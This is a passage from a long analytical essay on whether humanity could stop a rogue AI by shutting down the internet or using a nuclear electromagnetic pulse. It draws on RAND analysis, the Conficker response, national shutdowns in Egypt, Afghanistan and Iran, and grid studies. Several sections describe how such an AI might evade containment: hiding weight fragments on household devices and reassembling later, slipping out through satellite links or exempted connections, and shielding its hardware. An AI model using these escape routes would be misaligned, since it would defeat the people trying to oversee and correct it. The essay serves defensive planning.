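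Shutting down the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that matches names to numerical addresses, would have a delayed effect. Internet providers and other organisations keep copies of recent answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. Software that already has the numerical addresses does not need the directory at all. "DNS is a solution to a human problem," he writes, and losing it might hardly affect a capable AI. It would affect hospitals, banks and shops, because nearly all of their software finds other computers by name.

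The most thorough approach would be to disconnect the physical links. Networks exchange traffic in buildings called exchange points, and fibre-optic cables on the seabed carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. Counts of active exchange points range from about 1,000 to more than 1,500, and more than 600 submarine cables were in use or planned in early 2025. Traffic is unevenly spread among them, so disabling a minority could cause serious disruption and might cut off whole regions. But connections within countries would still work, as would satellites and large technology companies' private cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time to matter.

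Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet "was built to survive the loss of any part of it", whether the attacker is a person or an AI model. He meant this as a reason to doubt that an AI could take it over. The same redundancy also protects the internet from a government trying to switch it off.

### What would have to be true

For the first two layers, Vermeer lists the assumptions that must hold for a shutdown to work. For the physical layer, he describes the obstacles, which imply similar assumptions.

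| Layer | What would have to be true | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between networks | The United States could control nearly all the backbone networks at once; the AI could not set up fast routes through other networks; the shutdown would take effect quickly | Possibly feasible for a time, but very difficult; the assumption about other routes may be unrealistic |
| Names | The United States could shut down all the root servers by itself; the AI needs names in order to spread; stored copies of the directory would not be enough to keep it working | Perhaps the most tractable; the assumption that the AI needs names may be particularly unrealistic |
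| Cables and exchange points | Nearly every country would agree; thousands of people could disconnect hundreds of sites in time; the remaining links would carry too little to matter | Probably infeasible with the internet as it is |

The plan has serious problems even if the AI is less capable than Vermeer imagines. He calls control of the backbone networks the foremost barrier to a shutdown of routing, and that barrier doesn't depend on the AI's abilities. He also says that stored copies of the directory would keep most names working for the first day, and a rogue AI of modest ability could do a great deal in that time. A sceptic could still object, with some justification, that Vermeer imagines an implausibly clever opponent, since the two assumptions he singles out as unrealistic both concern the AI's abilities.

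### Removing the AI without the internet

Even if the shutdown worked, every copy of the AI would still be running on its own machine and could still operate any equipment attached to it. Vermeer says of all three layers that a shutdown might contain the AI, but people would have to eradicate it by some other means and coordinate that work without the internet.

They would also have to finish before anyone restored the network. In Gruetzemacher's example, a rogue AI hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When news reports suggest that restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about how the first attempt to stop it worked. This is speculation, and an AI spread over household devices would run very slowly, but the example shows why little activity on the network would be poor evidence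 that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher's only certain remedy is to restore the power but leave the network off indefinitely, or to replace the network and computing equipment altogether. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

Removing a rogue AI from personal computers would be much harder than removing it from data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that you would have to find all of it first.

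An accident in July 2024 gives some idea of the labour involved. A faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, and some organisations took days to recover. Those technicians knew what was wrong, could still use the internet on other machines, and were not looking for something that was trying to hide.

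Security specialists have also fought a program that spread by itself and whose author changed it in response to their efforts. Conficker, a computer worm that first appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows machines. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new website names a day, and the worm's unknown author could use any of them to send instructions. Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet names formed a working group to register or block those names first. In February 2009 the author released a version that would try 50,000 names a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them, and largely succeeded.

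The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that members considered their biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. The author still updated nearly a million of them, and the later version could pass updates directly between infected machines without using domain names. Members considered their biggest failure to be that millions of computers remained infected, though some doubted that complete removal was ever realistic. Microsoft had released a patch that blocked the infection weeks before the worm appeared, but one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. The study relied on interviews with 15 members of the group, who may have judged their own work generously. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN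 (2010), the body that coordinates internet names.

The response to the Conficker worm gives some hope that a rogue AI could be contained, but suggests that removing it would be difficult. Conficker was far simpler than a rogue AI would be, and the people fighting it had a working internet throughout.

Vermeer's third option is meant partly to solve the removal problem. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target, in which case people could lose control of it too. But its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for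 computing power.

A hunter would need the network to reach its targets, so a shutdown would strand it along with the copies it was pursuing. Vermeer suggests releasing such tools before restricting the internet, but waiting for the hunter to finish would give the rogue AI more time to spread.

### How far a partial shutdown would help

Gruetzemacher accepts Vermeer's view that a global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that partial disruption could still hamper the AI, though probably not stop it from spreading. How much partial disruption helps depends on how early it starts and how much it blocks. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how to contain computer worms, focusing on reaction speed, the blocking method and how widely networks apply it.

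Simple arithmetic shows why speed and coverage matter so much. If the number of copies doubles every *T* hours, and a shutdown then blocks a fraction *b* of the attempts to spread, the doubling time rises to *T*/(1 − *b*). Suppose ten copies exist and the number doubles every hour:

- With no shutdown, there are about 10,000 copies after ten hours.
- With an immediate shutdown that blocks 90 per cent of attempts, the number doubles every ten hours, so there are 20 copies.
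- If the same shutdown starts ten hours late, it has to deal with 10,000 copies, and another 10,000 appear over the following ten hours.

Real growth would probably be slower, for the reason Thickstun gave. Ten thousand copies of the trillion-number model described earlier would need about 80,000 high-end chips and as much electricity as a large data centre. An AI would struggle to find that much equipment unnoticed, though a smaller model would need less.

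By slowing connections, a partial shutdown could do much to keep a large model from spreading while barely affecting cooperation between existing copies. Sending the trillion-number model's terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a fast 10-gigabit link, but more than four and a half days over a 20-megabit satellite connection. A page of written instructions would take less than a second even over an old telephone modem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a message board, and a similar group could do so over almost any connection that survived.

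A card payment or a hospital's order for blood is also a small message, so a shutdown that left slow links open could spare some essential services if operators gave their messages priority. A shutdown thorough enough to stop the AI's messages would stop these too. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces among the functions that rely on the internet, and expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm. The harm to people would depend on which services failed and for how long.

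Even a complete shutdown could not undo what the AI had already started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people and other systems may already have acted on its outputs. For example, if the AI had persuaded someone to carry out an attack, disconnecting it would not stop that person.

### International consent and preparation

If other governments agreed to a shutdown, they could order the networks on their own territory to shut down, so the United States would not have to control every network itself. They could also search their territory for copies of the AI, which may be the greater benefit, since American officials could not do that for them. Their agreement would not stop the AI from using stored addresses or unofficial routes.

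More than 100 countries cooperated within weeks against the Conficker worm, but they only had to block domain names that hardly anyone wanted. Giving up their own internet access would harm them far more, and some governments would suspect American motives or wait for better proof. If one large country refused, the others could cut their links to it, but this would contain the AI only if no copies of it were already in those other countries.

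Preparation would make the most difference to the physical layer. Vermeer considers a robust disconnection infeasible unless the internet is first restructured so that operators can disconnect it promptly. Network operators could install the equipment for this, and governments could decide who gives the order and how to confirm it. Utilities, hospitals and emergency services could have separate networks that keep working, and the teams removing the AI would need one too. These networks could have no link to the rest of the internet, because the AI could use it as well.

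Gruetzemacher recommends agreeing in advance on how countries would disconnect from one another, mainly for accidental losses of control. He also wants the disconnection mechanisms to cut connections by default if anyone compromises them. This would make them harder for a rogue AI to disable, but a hostile state or a criminal could cause an outage by tampering with them. A government could also use them against its own population. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) describes the internet shutdowns up to that time as local and self-inflicted.

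Rehearsals would be cheaper than new equipment. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises could reveal gaps in American planning, but they cannot show what other governments would agree to.

### RAND's general conclusions

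Vermeer draws three conclusions from all the options he examined. First, existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, even if the threat is clear and the authorities accept severe collateral damage, so researchers need to look for better ones. Second, governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis so that they can rely on rapid local, regional and national responses rather than on one country acting for the whole world. Third, preventing such an AI from arising is most important because there may be no effective remedy.

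Vermeer's advice to plan ahead is the best supported, since several of the obstacles to an internet shutdown result directly from assuming that the United States acts alone and without warning. His conclusion about existing tools is more tentative than it sounds, because he tested only three kinds of measure and left out the local ones he favours in his advice on planning. His argument for prevention is convincing for the AI he assumed, which can survive without people and find its own way across damaged networks. The authorities would have more options against an AI that still depended on a few data centres, provided they found those data centres before it moved.

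## What happened when governments switched off national networks

Nobody has tried to shut down the internet worldwide, but several governments have disconnected their own countries. Egypt did so in 2011, Afghanistan in 2025 and Iran twice in 2026. All three governments wanted to control people, not a computer program, so these cases are only indirect evidence about stopping a rogue AI. They are better evidence of how quickly a state can cut a country off, what stays connected, and how people fare when they lose communications but still have electricity.

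Most measurements of these shutdowns come from organisations outside the affected countries. Some check whether a country's networks still appear in the lists of reachable addresses that routers exchange. Others send test messages to millions of addresses and count the replies, or record how much traffic crosses the border.

### Egypt, 2011

The Egyptian government disconnected the country from the internet shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests. Internet providers withdrew their routes from the lists that routers exchange. According to Lantern's summary of the measurements, about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared within 20 minutes. Lantern makes software for evading censorship. Little more than an hour after the shutdown began, 176 blocks remained. Service returned on 2 February, after almost five and a half days, and most of the blocks were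 back within half an hour. CircleID (2011) reported that the government also shut down most mobile phone services for part of that time.

Egypt's internet shutdown was incomplete. *How Egypt shut down the internet* (Williams, 2011) reports that one of ten providers, Noor Data Networks, seemed largely unaffected at first. Noor connected to the outside world through a foreign-operated undersea cable.

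Withdrawing routes also left a gap, because it stops outsiders from reaching a machine but doesn't stop the machine from sending data out. According to Lantern, some Egyptian computers infected with Conficker, the worm described earlier, kept sending traffic abroad after their routes were withdrawn because nobody was filtering it, though they could not receive replies. Most of the worm's traffic stopped, so the gap was small, but a program that only needed to send data could have used it.

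The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, about $18 million a day. This estimate covered lost business for telephone and internet companies but not for industries that depend on them, such as call centres and tourism, so the total cost was probably higher.

### Afghanistan, 2025

The Taliban government began by cutting fibre-optic connections province by province in mid-September 2025, saying it wanted to prevent immorality. Telecoms companies tried to negotiate but failed, according to the Internet Society (2025). Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025) reports that as many as 15 provinces lost service.

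On 29 September the Taliban government extended the cut to all of Afghanistan. The network traffic analysis company Kentik (2025) timed it at 5:08 p.m. in Kabul. IODA, an American university project that monitors outages, reported that responses to test messages fell to less than 5 per cent (*Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan*, 2025).

Afghanistan's fibre network also carried its mobile phone system. The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) reports that for 48 hours, people across the country had no internet and could not make mobile calls or send text messages. The authorities gave the public no warning. An order meant to stop web browsing can therefore cut off phone service too, so officials who shut down the internet may not be able to coordinate by mobile phone.

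Some of the damage was avoidable, because operators could evidently exempt chosen users if they had a few days to arrange it. The United Nations found that during the earlier provincial cuts, some government offices, consulates, banks and UN offices got their connections back while everyone around them stayed offline.

### Iran, January to May 2026

Iran's first shutdown of 2026 began on 8 January, as protests over economic hardship grew. The Supreme National Security Council gave the order to the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, which runs the country's main international gateway, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Although the state is highly centralised, the shutdown took more than two hours. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) uses Kentik's data to show that traffic started to fall at 8 p.m. local time and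 had almost ceased by 10:15.

Unlike Egypt, Iran left most of its routes in place and discarded the traffic at the gateway. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that between 80 and 88 per cent of the country's address blocks remained visible to the world's routers, so anyone monitoring only the routes would have missed the shutdown. This method allowed the government to let chosen users through while blocking the rest.

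At first, almost nobody in Iran could get through. Filterwatch reports that the authorities also shut down mobile phones, landlines and the National Information Network, a domestic network the state had spent more than a decade building so that Iran could function without foreign connections. Yet the same report describes volunteers using domestic infrastructure, "which stayed operational under the blackout", to run a decentralised messaging app for hundreds of thousands of people. Most likely, the authorities closed most domestic services to the public while much of the underlying equipment kept working.

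Text messages began to return on 15 January and domestic platforms by 17 January, as losses mounted and foreign pressure grew. Google Search followed a day later. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) dates the end of the shutdown to 18 January, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it to 25 January. In mid-February traffic was still about 40 per cent below its earlier level.

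The second shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of American and Israeli air strikes, and lasted 87 days, until 26 May. Traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of previous levels, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic. Before January, scans from abroad had found about 935,000 reachable machines in Iran. They found about 19,000 at the lowest point of the first shutdown and between 10,000 and 11,000 for much of the second.

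The machines that stayed reachable belonged mostly to mobile operators, hosting companies and the state's own backbone. Some had never depended on Iran's gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98 per cent of the routes they observed to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, ran through sites in other countries. SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video services, kept 5 of its 15 address blocks online because a British company carried them. The gateway could not block those addresses without disrupting the British company's other customers.

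More traffic also got through the second shutdown as it went on. Officials and their allies had "white SIM cards" with unrestricted access, and telephone companies began selling a similar service to approved businesses and academics. Madory (2026) reports in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that by mid-April the traffic getting through was orders of magnitude larger than during the January shutdown. Smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had already connected thousands of people in January, although the authorities jammed the signal in some cities.

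It was hard to tell from outside Iran whether the shutdown was still in force. During the second shutdown, the number of Iranian machines detected by scans rose sevenfold, and after each restoration it reached 3.6 times the normal level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested the extra machines and found that most did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was sending identical replies for whole blocks of addresses, including some that cannot belong to any device. Such replies could mislead a government that relied on outside scans to confirm that another country had isolated a rogue AI. The government could also wrongly conclude that the AI was isolated, because the scans cannot reach machines on a domestic network like Iran's.

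### The harm to people

Afghanistan's two-day internet shutdown halted businesses, banks, airports and schools, according to CADE's *Internet restored in Afghanistan after 48-hour shutdown* (2025). Airlines cancelled flights to and from Kabul. The shutdowns also hindered healthcare, according to Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2025). Earlier provincial cuts had kept people from using customs and passport offices and from attending online classes, which were among the few forms of education left to many women and girls. United Nations aid workers responding to an earthquake had to rely on radio and a few satellite links.

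These accounts show which services stopped, but nobody knows how many patients went without treatment or how many people could not call for help. The loss of telephones was probably the most dangerous part of both the Afghan shutdown and Iran's first one, because people in medical emergencies need to call an ambulance. Excess deaths in Iran would be especially hard to count because the January shutdown coincided with a violent crackdown and the later one with a war, and both killed people directly.

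The effect on food and fuel is also uncertain. Two days is too short for most shops to run out. Iran's second shutdown lasted long enough to affect supplies, but people still had a degraded domestic network and would have been able to make many ordinary payments. The main harm on record is to livelihoods. The Iranian government says around 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. In April, RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* quoted an estimate from Afshin Kolahi, a Chamber of Commerce official, that between 300,000 and 500,000 employees of small online businesses could lose their jobs, few of them with any insurance.

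Several people have estimated the daily cost to Iran. Simon Migliano, a privacy analyst interviewed in Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026), has the clearest method. He used a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks that uses international economic statistics to estimate how much output a country loses when its digital economy goes offline.

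| Who made the estimate | Reported by | Loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Migliano | Fox News | $37.4 million | Productivity, online transactions and remote work |
| Sattar Hashemi, communications minister | RFE/RL | $35 million | The core of the digital economy |
| Sattar Hashemi | Fox News | 5 trillion rials | The digital economy |
| Sattar Hashemi | Fox News | Nearly 50 trillion rials | The wider economy |
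| Afshin Kolahi | RFE/RL | $30–40 million direct, $70–80 million indirect | Not specified |

The estimates differ more than they seem to. At January's exchange rate of very roughly 1.5 million rials to the dollar, 50 trillion rials is about $33 million. One account of the minister's figures gives a loss of about that size for the digital economy, while the other gives it for the wider economy, so the two accounts differ tenfold on how much he thought the digital economy was losing. Kolahi's figures are also ambiguous. He compared the damage to losing four $20 million bridges a day, which suggests that his $80 million is a total and not an addition to the direct losses.

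If the daily loss was between $35 million and $80 million, the 87-day shutdown cost roughly $3 billion to $7 billion. Iran's economy produces about $1 billion a day, so the loss would be between 3 and 8 per cent of output during the shutdown. Even this wide range could be wrong. Many businesses would have lost customers because of the war anyway, and the figures don't include harms such as a missed ambulance or a term of lost schooling.

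The cases suggest that harm depends at least as much on what a government cuts as on how long the cut lasts. Iran kept its people off the foreign internet for almost three months. It also tried to shut down the domestic network and the telephones, but began to reverse this after about a week. Afghanistan's comparable shutdown lasted two days. Neither government had to restore service when it did, but these cases do not show that a modern country could go without all communications for months.

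### Why these governments could do it

Iran has two international gateways, one of which carries the great majority of the traffic. The government also controls all the major telecoms operators in one way or another, according to Aceto and colleagues. When the head of Irancell, a large mobile operator, disagreed about how to carry out the January shutdown, the authorities replaced him with a man with close ties to the defence ministry, Filterwatch reports. Egypt had more providers, but few enough for officials to contact each one in an evening.

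The United States, by contrast, has many private networks and no central gateway, so an order to disconnect would have to reach hundreds or thousands of firms, some of which would consult their lawyers. If each firm independently had a 99 per cent chance of complying in time, the chance that all of them complied would be about 90 per cent with 10 firms and less than 1 per cent with 500.

Real firms do not decide independently whether to disconnect. A government that wants to silence protesters can also tolerate a few firms staying connected, and Egypt's shutdown was effective against protesters even though the internet provider Noor stayed online. A rogue AI might need only one such connection, so a shutdown that works well against a population could still fail against the AI.

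Iran had also spent years preparing a domestic network designed to work alone. Without it, an 87-day cut would have done far more damage, because banks and shops would have lost the foreign services their software relied on. Few countries with open internet connections have built anything similar.

### What a rogue AI could have gone on doing

None of these governments faced a rogue AI, so any lesson about one is an inference. A system already running on servers inside Egypt or Iran would probably have kept running, since the electricity stayed on. Copies in different cities might also have kept working together over the domestic network. The Iranian volunteers' messaging app also had to pass data between many machines during the January shutdown, and it shows that this was technically possible for at least some programs.

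Getting a copy out of the country would have been harder, though probably not impossible. The system could have looked for a Starlink terminal, a white SIM card or a cloud company with foreign connections. At the satellite speed used in the previous section, sending the weights of a large model would take less than five days, and Iran's second shutdown lasted 87 days. A transfer that large might well have attracted attention because so little other traffic was crossing the border. Short instructions sent to copies abroad would have been much harder to notice.

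Iran left many of these openings on purpose, for officials and favoured businesses, and added more because a complete shutdown did so much damage. A government that feared an AI more than it feared its own citizens could close them, but it would face the same damage.

Shutdowns look more promising as a way to keep an AI out. If the system were running abroad and had not yet reached a country, blocking 99 per cent of cross-border traffic would greatly reduce its opportunities to break in, and Iran has sustained such a block for months.

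Satellite internet could make even this kind of isolation harder. On 30 September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, reportedly said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collected the remark from social media posts, including some by Persian-language news outlets abroad. Digital Impact Lab suspected that he mainly wanted to discourage people from buying terminals, and noted that terminals with batteries or generators might stay online through a power cut.

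## Disabling power grids with a nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most destructive proposal for stopping a rogue AI is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which Vermeer examined alongside an internet shutdown. The nuclear explosions that produce it would be too high for the blast to reach anyone below, but the pulse would probably damage the public's electricity supply more reliably than the AI's chips. The likely death toll is disputed, and very little evidence supports the best-known claim, that a year without power could kill up to 90 per cent of Americans.

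### What a pulse does to electronics and power lines

Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose from the air. The Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which produces an intense radio pulse that reaches everything within sight of the explosion. In *Statement by Dr. Lowell Wood* (1999), Wood, a physicist at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compared the pulse to severe static electricity "everywhere, all at once". He told Congress that it would be over in about a millionth of a second and that people would not feel it.

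Metal objects act as aerials. The pulse creates a voltage in them that can restart or burn out connected electronics. A long wire collects more energy than a short one, so a device is more vulnerable when attached to a long cable. Most lightning protection reacts too slowly to help.

The pulse also has a slower effect on power lines. As the fireball expands, it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives a nearly steady current along the lines and into the transformers at their ends. Transformers use an iron core to raise or lower voltage, and engineers design them for current that keeps reversing direction. A steady current magnetises the core too strongly one way, so the magnetic field leaks into the surrounding metal and heats it. The transformer also draws extra current, which lowers the voltage on the grid. If this happens in many transformers at once, the grid can collapse even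 if none is damaged. Solar storms have a similar but weaker effect. One blacked out Quebec in March 1989, and the utility restored most of the supply in about nine hours.

Evidence from real explosions is old and patchy. In 1962 an American nuclear test over the Pacific affected Hawaii, more than 800 miles away. At the House Small Business Committee hearing *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999), Wood said that the pulse had shut down radio stations, stopped cars and burned out telephone systems. Hawaii did not lose its power grid, however, and a 1989 study by Charles Vittitoe of Sandia National Laboratories described more modest damage, including the failure of about 30 strings of street lights.

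Electronics have changed greatly since then. Wood warned that ever-smaller transistors would be easier to destroy, while Vermeer points out that many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. It is hard to know which change matters more, because a treaty ended such tests in 1963 and nobody has exposed a modern data centre to a real pulse.

### Why data centres may survive better than the grid

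Buildings weaken the fast pulse before it reaches the equipment inside. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, while masonry and concrete weaken it less, but still significantly. Vermeer thinks the materials and designs used for large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Much of their data also travels through fibre-optic cables, which do not pick up a voltage, although the electronics at each end can still fail.

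The grid has almost none of these advantages. It is largely made up of long metal lines in the open air, connected to substations full of control equipment. So a pulse could black out a region while leaving many of the computers in its data centres intact. If the data centres' generators and cooling controls also survived, those computers could keep running on stored diesel.

Vermeer focuses on destroying electronics with the fast pulse and treats grid damage mainly as a side effect, though he suggests that future work could consider damaging the grid to deny the AI power. As with any other grid-wide shutdown, the weakness would be that data centres have backup power.

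Hidden copies of the AI would be even harder to destroy. According to Wood, physically small systems tend to withstand a pulse better than large ones because they have less metal to collect its energy. A switched-off disk in a metal cabinet could preserve the AI's weights until someone connected it to a working computer.

Deliberate protection is also fairly cheap. Wood put the cost of shielding military equipment at 3 to 10 per cent of its lifetime cost if engineers designed it in from the start, and said that thin metal enclosures provided most of the protection. A rogue AI that controlled its own buildings or robots might protect them in the same way. Hospitals and electricity companies could too, but they would have to do it years before the emergency.

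### RAND's four conditions

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable response only if all of these were true:

- It would do enough damage to the electronics that the AI depends on.
- The United States would have enough weapons of a suitable design, and the means to deliver them.
- It would harm the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it harmed humanity's efforts to survive.
- It would not be likely to provoke a massive nuclear counterattack.

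The amount of damage is uncertain, and Vermeer sees no practical way to resolve that uncertainty. The effect on a device depends on its shielding, its internal protection, the direction and length of its cables, and whether it is switched on. Laboratory tests can examine these factors one at a time, but only a real pulse would show what would happen to a whole country's equipment. A government would be taking an irreversible step without knowing whether it would work.

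Whether there are enough weapons depends on how much ground they would have to cover. A pulse can reach a very large area, but it is close to full strength over only a small part of that area. Vermeer assumes that the United States has, or could acquire, enough weapons for a limited set of known sites, such as one country's data centres. Covering a substantial share of the world's land would take far more. If officials knew where the AI was running, they would have less drastic options, such as Vermeer's suggestion of cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

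The comparison of harms is the hardest condition to judge. People would need computers, telephones and electricity to find any surviving copies of the AI and repair the damage. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse might disable its opponents and leave it free to continue.

Nuclear retaliation could be as dangerous as the AI. The United States would have to cripple other countries' infrastructure to have a worldwide effect, and without warning and a credible explanation, its missiles would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks even partner nations might respond in kind. Telling other governments first could reduce the risk, but they would have to believe that the AI was real, that the United States was not exploiting the crisis, and that the message had not come from the AI. They would also have very little time to decide.

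These conditions conflict. More explosions would improve the chance of destroying the AI's hardware but do more harm to people and look more like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions could hold, especially for a worldwide attack. He still leaves a pulse as a last resort, particularly against an AI that controls robots or other physical equipment.

Even then, a government would need some idea of how many people the blackout would kill. An attack that killed a small fraction of the population might be defensible if the alternative were human extinction, but one that killed nine people in ten would come close to causing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

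### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

The 90 per cent figure seems to have entered the congressional record through a novel. On 10 July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland described an advance copy of William Forstchen's *One Second After* to William Graham, the physicist who chaired a commission Congress had set up to study the threat of a pulse attack. In the novel, 90 per cent of Americans are dead a year after such an attack. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range," according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2008).

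Graham supported this by saying that a tenth of the US population of about 300 million would be 30 million, probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy. SurvivalBlog's *Letter Re*, a reader's letter and so a weak source, quotes an interview in which he gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent and said one had to look back to the population of the 1800s.

The historical number is about right, since the 1860 census counted 31 million people. But the country could evidently have fed more people than lived there, because its population had grown by about a third in the previous ten years. Modern Americans would also begin with better seed, more cleared land and large stocks of grain, much of which they normally feed to animals or turn into fuel.

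Other differences suggest that fewer people would survive. Americans in 1860 had horses, hand tools, wells and the skills to use them, while most people now live in cities that depend on pumped water and daily deliveries. The number who survived the first year could therefore be higher or lower than 30 million. A proper estimate would have to account for how long the power would be off and where, how much food and water people could still get, how disease would spread and how much help would arrive, but Graham's comparison includes none of these.

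Other members of the commission may have been less sure. Later that day, Bartlett told the House that when he asked them about the novel, they said "it might not be quite that bad" (Congressional Record, 2008). The commission's report that year warned that many people might ultimately die but gave no percentage. One member, Gordon Soper, had told Bartlett's subcommittee in 1999 that the consequences of exposing the whole country's electronics to a pulse were "simply not calculable to any degree of certainty".

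Later speakers left out these doubts. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told a congressional hearing that a pulse from a weapon or a solar storm could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Hearing*. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, repeated "up to 90 percent" to the Senate and attributed it to a warning from the commission (Woolsey 2015), which made an answer about a novel sound like an official finding. *First Truths* (2016), published by the missile-defence campaign group High Frontier, retold the exchange between Bartlett and Graham.

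George Baker, an emeritus professor at James Madison University, told a hearing that at least half of Americans would die within a year without the grid, in remarks quoted on Friedemann's blog. The gap between half and 90 per cent is more than 100 million people, so these estimates are rough.

Estimates of the blackout's length have also been imprecise. In 1999, Bartlett recalled that the Russian politician Vladimir Lukin had told him a few weeks earlier that a pulse could shut down the United States for "a month or two". When Bartlett retold the story in 2008, he gave the length as "six months or so". Neither version supports assuming that the power would stay off for a year.

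### Would the blackout last a year?

A year-long national blackout would require damage that engineers could not quickly repair or work around, and people who predict one usually point to large transformers. Bartlett told the 2008 hearing that a pulse would destroy them. John Kappenman of the engineering company Metatech made a narrower claim in a 2010 study. He estimated that an extreme solar storm, which resembles the slow part of a pulse, could put more than 300 of the largest American transformers at risk.

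The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry largely funds, reached a much less severe conclusion. In 2017 it modelled how hot individual transformers would become and found only 3 to 14 at risk of heat damage, depending on where the explosion took place. In a fuller 2019 study that also covered the fast pulse, EPRI concluded that voltage could collapse across a region, perhaps several states or more, but it did not expect a nationwide blackout or widespread destruction of transformers.

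EPRI was more worried about relays, the electronic devices that detect faults and disconnect equipment before it is damaged. It estimated that the fast pulse could damage or disrupt relays at roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the points where transmission lines end. Graham had pointed out in 2008 that protective equipment shut the system down safely in the north-eastern blackout of 2003, and power returned within about two days. If a pulse disabled that equipment, he said, transformers might stay connected when they should not, and operators who did not know what had happened might damage more of them while trying to restore power.

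EPRI's 2019 study is the best evidence against a year-long blackout, but it expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts only if companies had first protected their electronics. Electricity companies would have to pay for that protection, so the industry has a financial interest in the study's conclusions. The study also used a weaker slow pulse than the congressional commission had recommended planning for, and it did not model the repeated explosions that a worldwide attack on an AI would need.

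In May 2024, the strongest solar storm in about two decades caused no major damage to American transformers, which is mildly reassuring. But the storm was much weaker than the slow part of a nuclear pulse and had no fast part, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

The 90 per cent figure looks much too high for the case Bartlett and Graham were discussing, because it would require nearly the whole grid to stay down for a year with little outside help. The figure is harder to dismiss for an attack large enough to stop a worldwide AI, though nobody has modelled such an attack.

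### How long new transformers take

Large transformers are slow to replace because manufacturers build most of them to order, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes. Bartlett said in 2008 that buying them from abroad would take about a year and a half. The wait has since grown, partly because of demand from new data centres. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

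These are waiting times for ordinary orders, so they do not show how long a blackout would last. In an emergency, utilities could use spares, move transformers from less important places and take over units that factories were building for other customers. In a 2012 trial, engineers moved three specially designed spares from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. Repair can also be faster than replacement. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California in 2013, the utility rerouted electricity around the site and had it working again in 27 days.

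Such measures could help much more if a few dozen transformers were lost than if hundreds were. They also depend on working roads, fuel, cranes and telephones. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and Wood told the 1999 hearing that in American planners' 1970s studies of recovery from nuclear war, the country remained stuck in the early twentieth century until electrical parts began to arrive from abroad. Foreign factories could still send parts after a pulse attack on the United States alone, but many of them might have no electricity if the United States had used pulses around the world to stop an AI.

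## Three blackouts: Spain and Portugal, Texas, Puerto Rico

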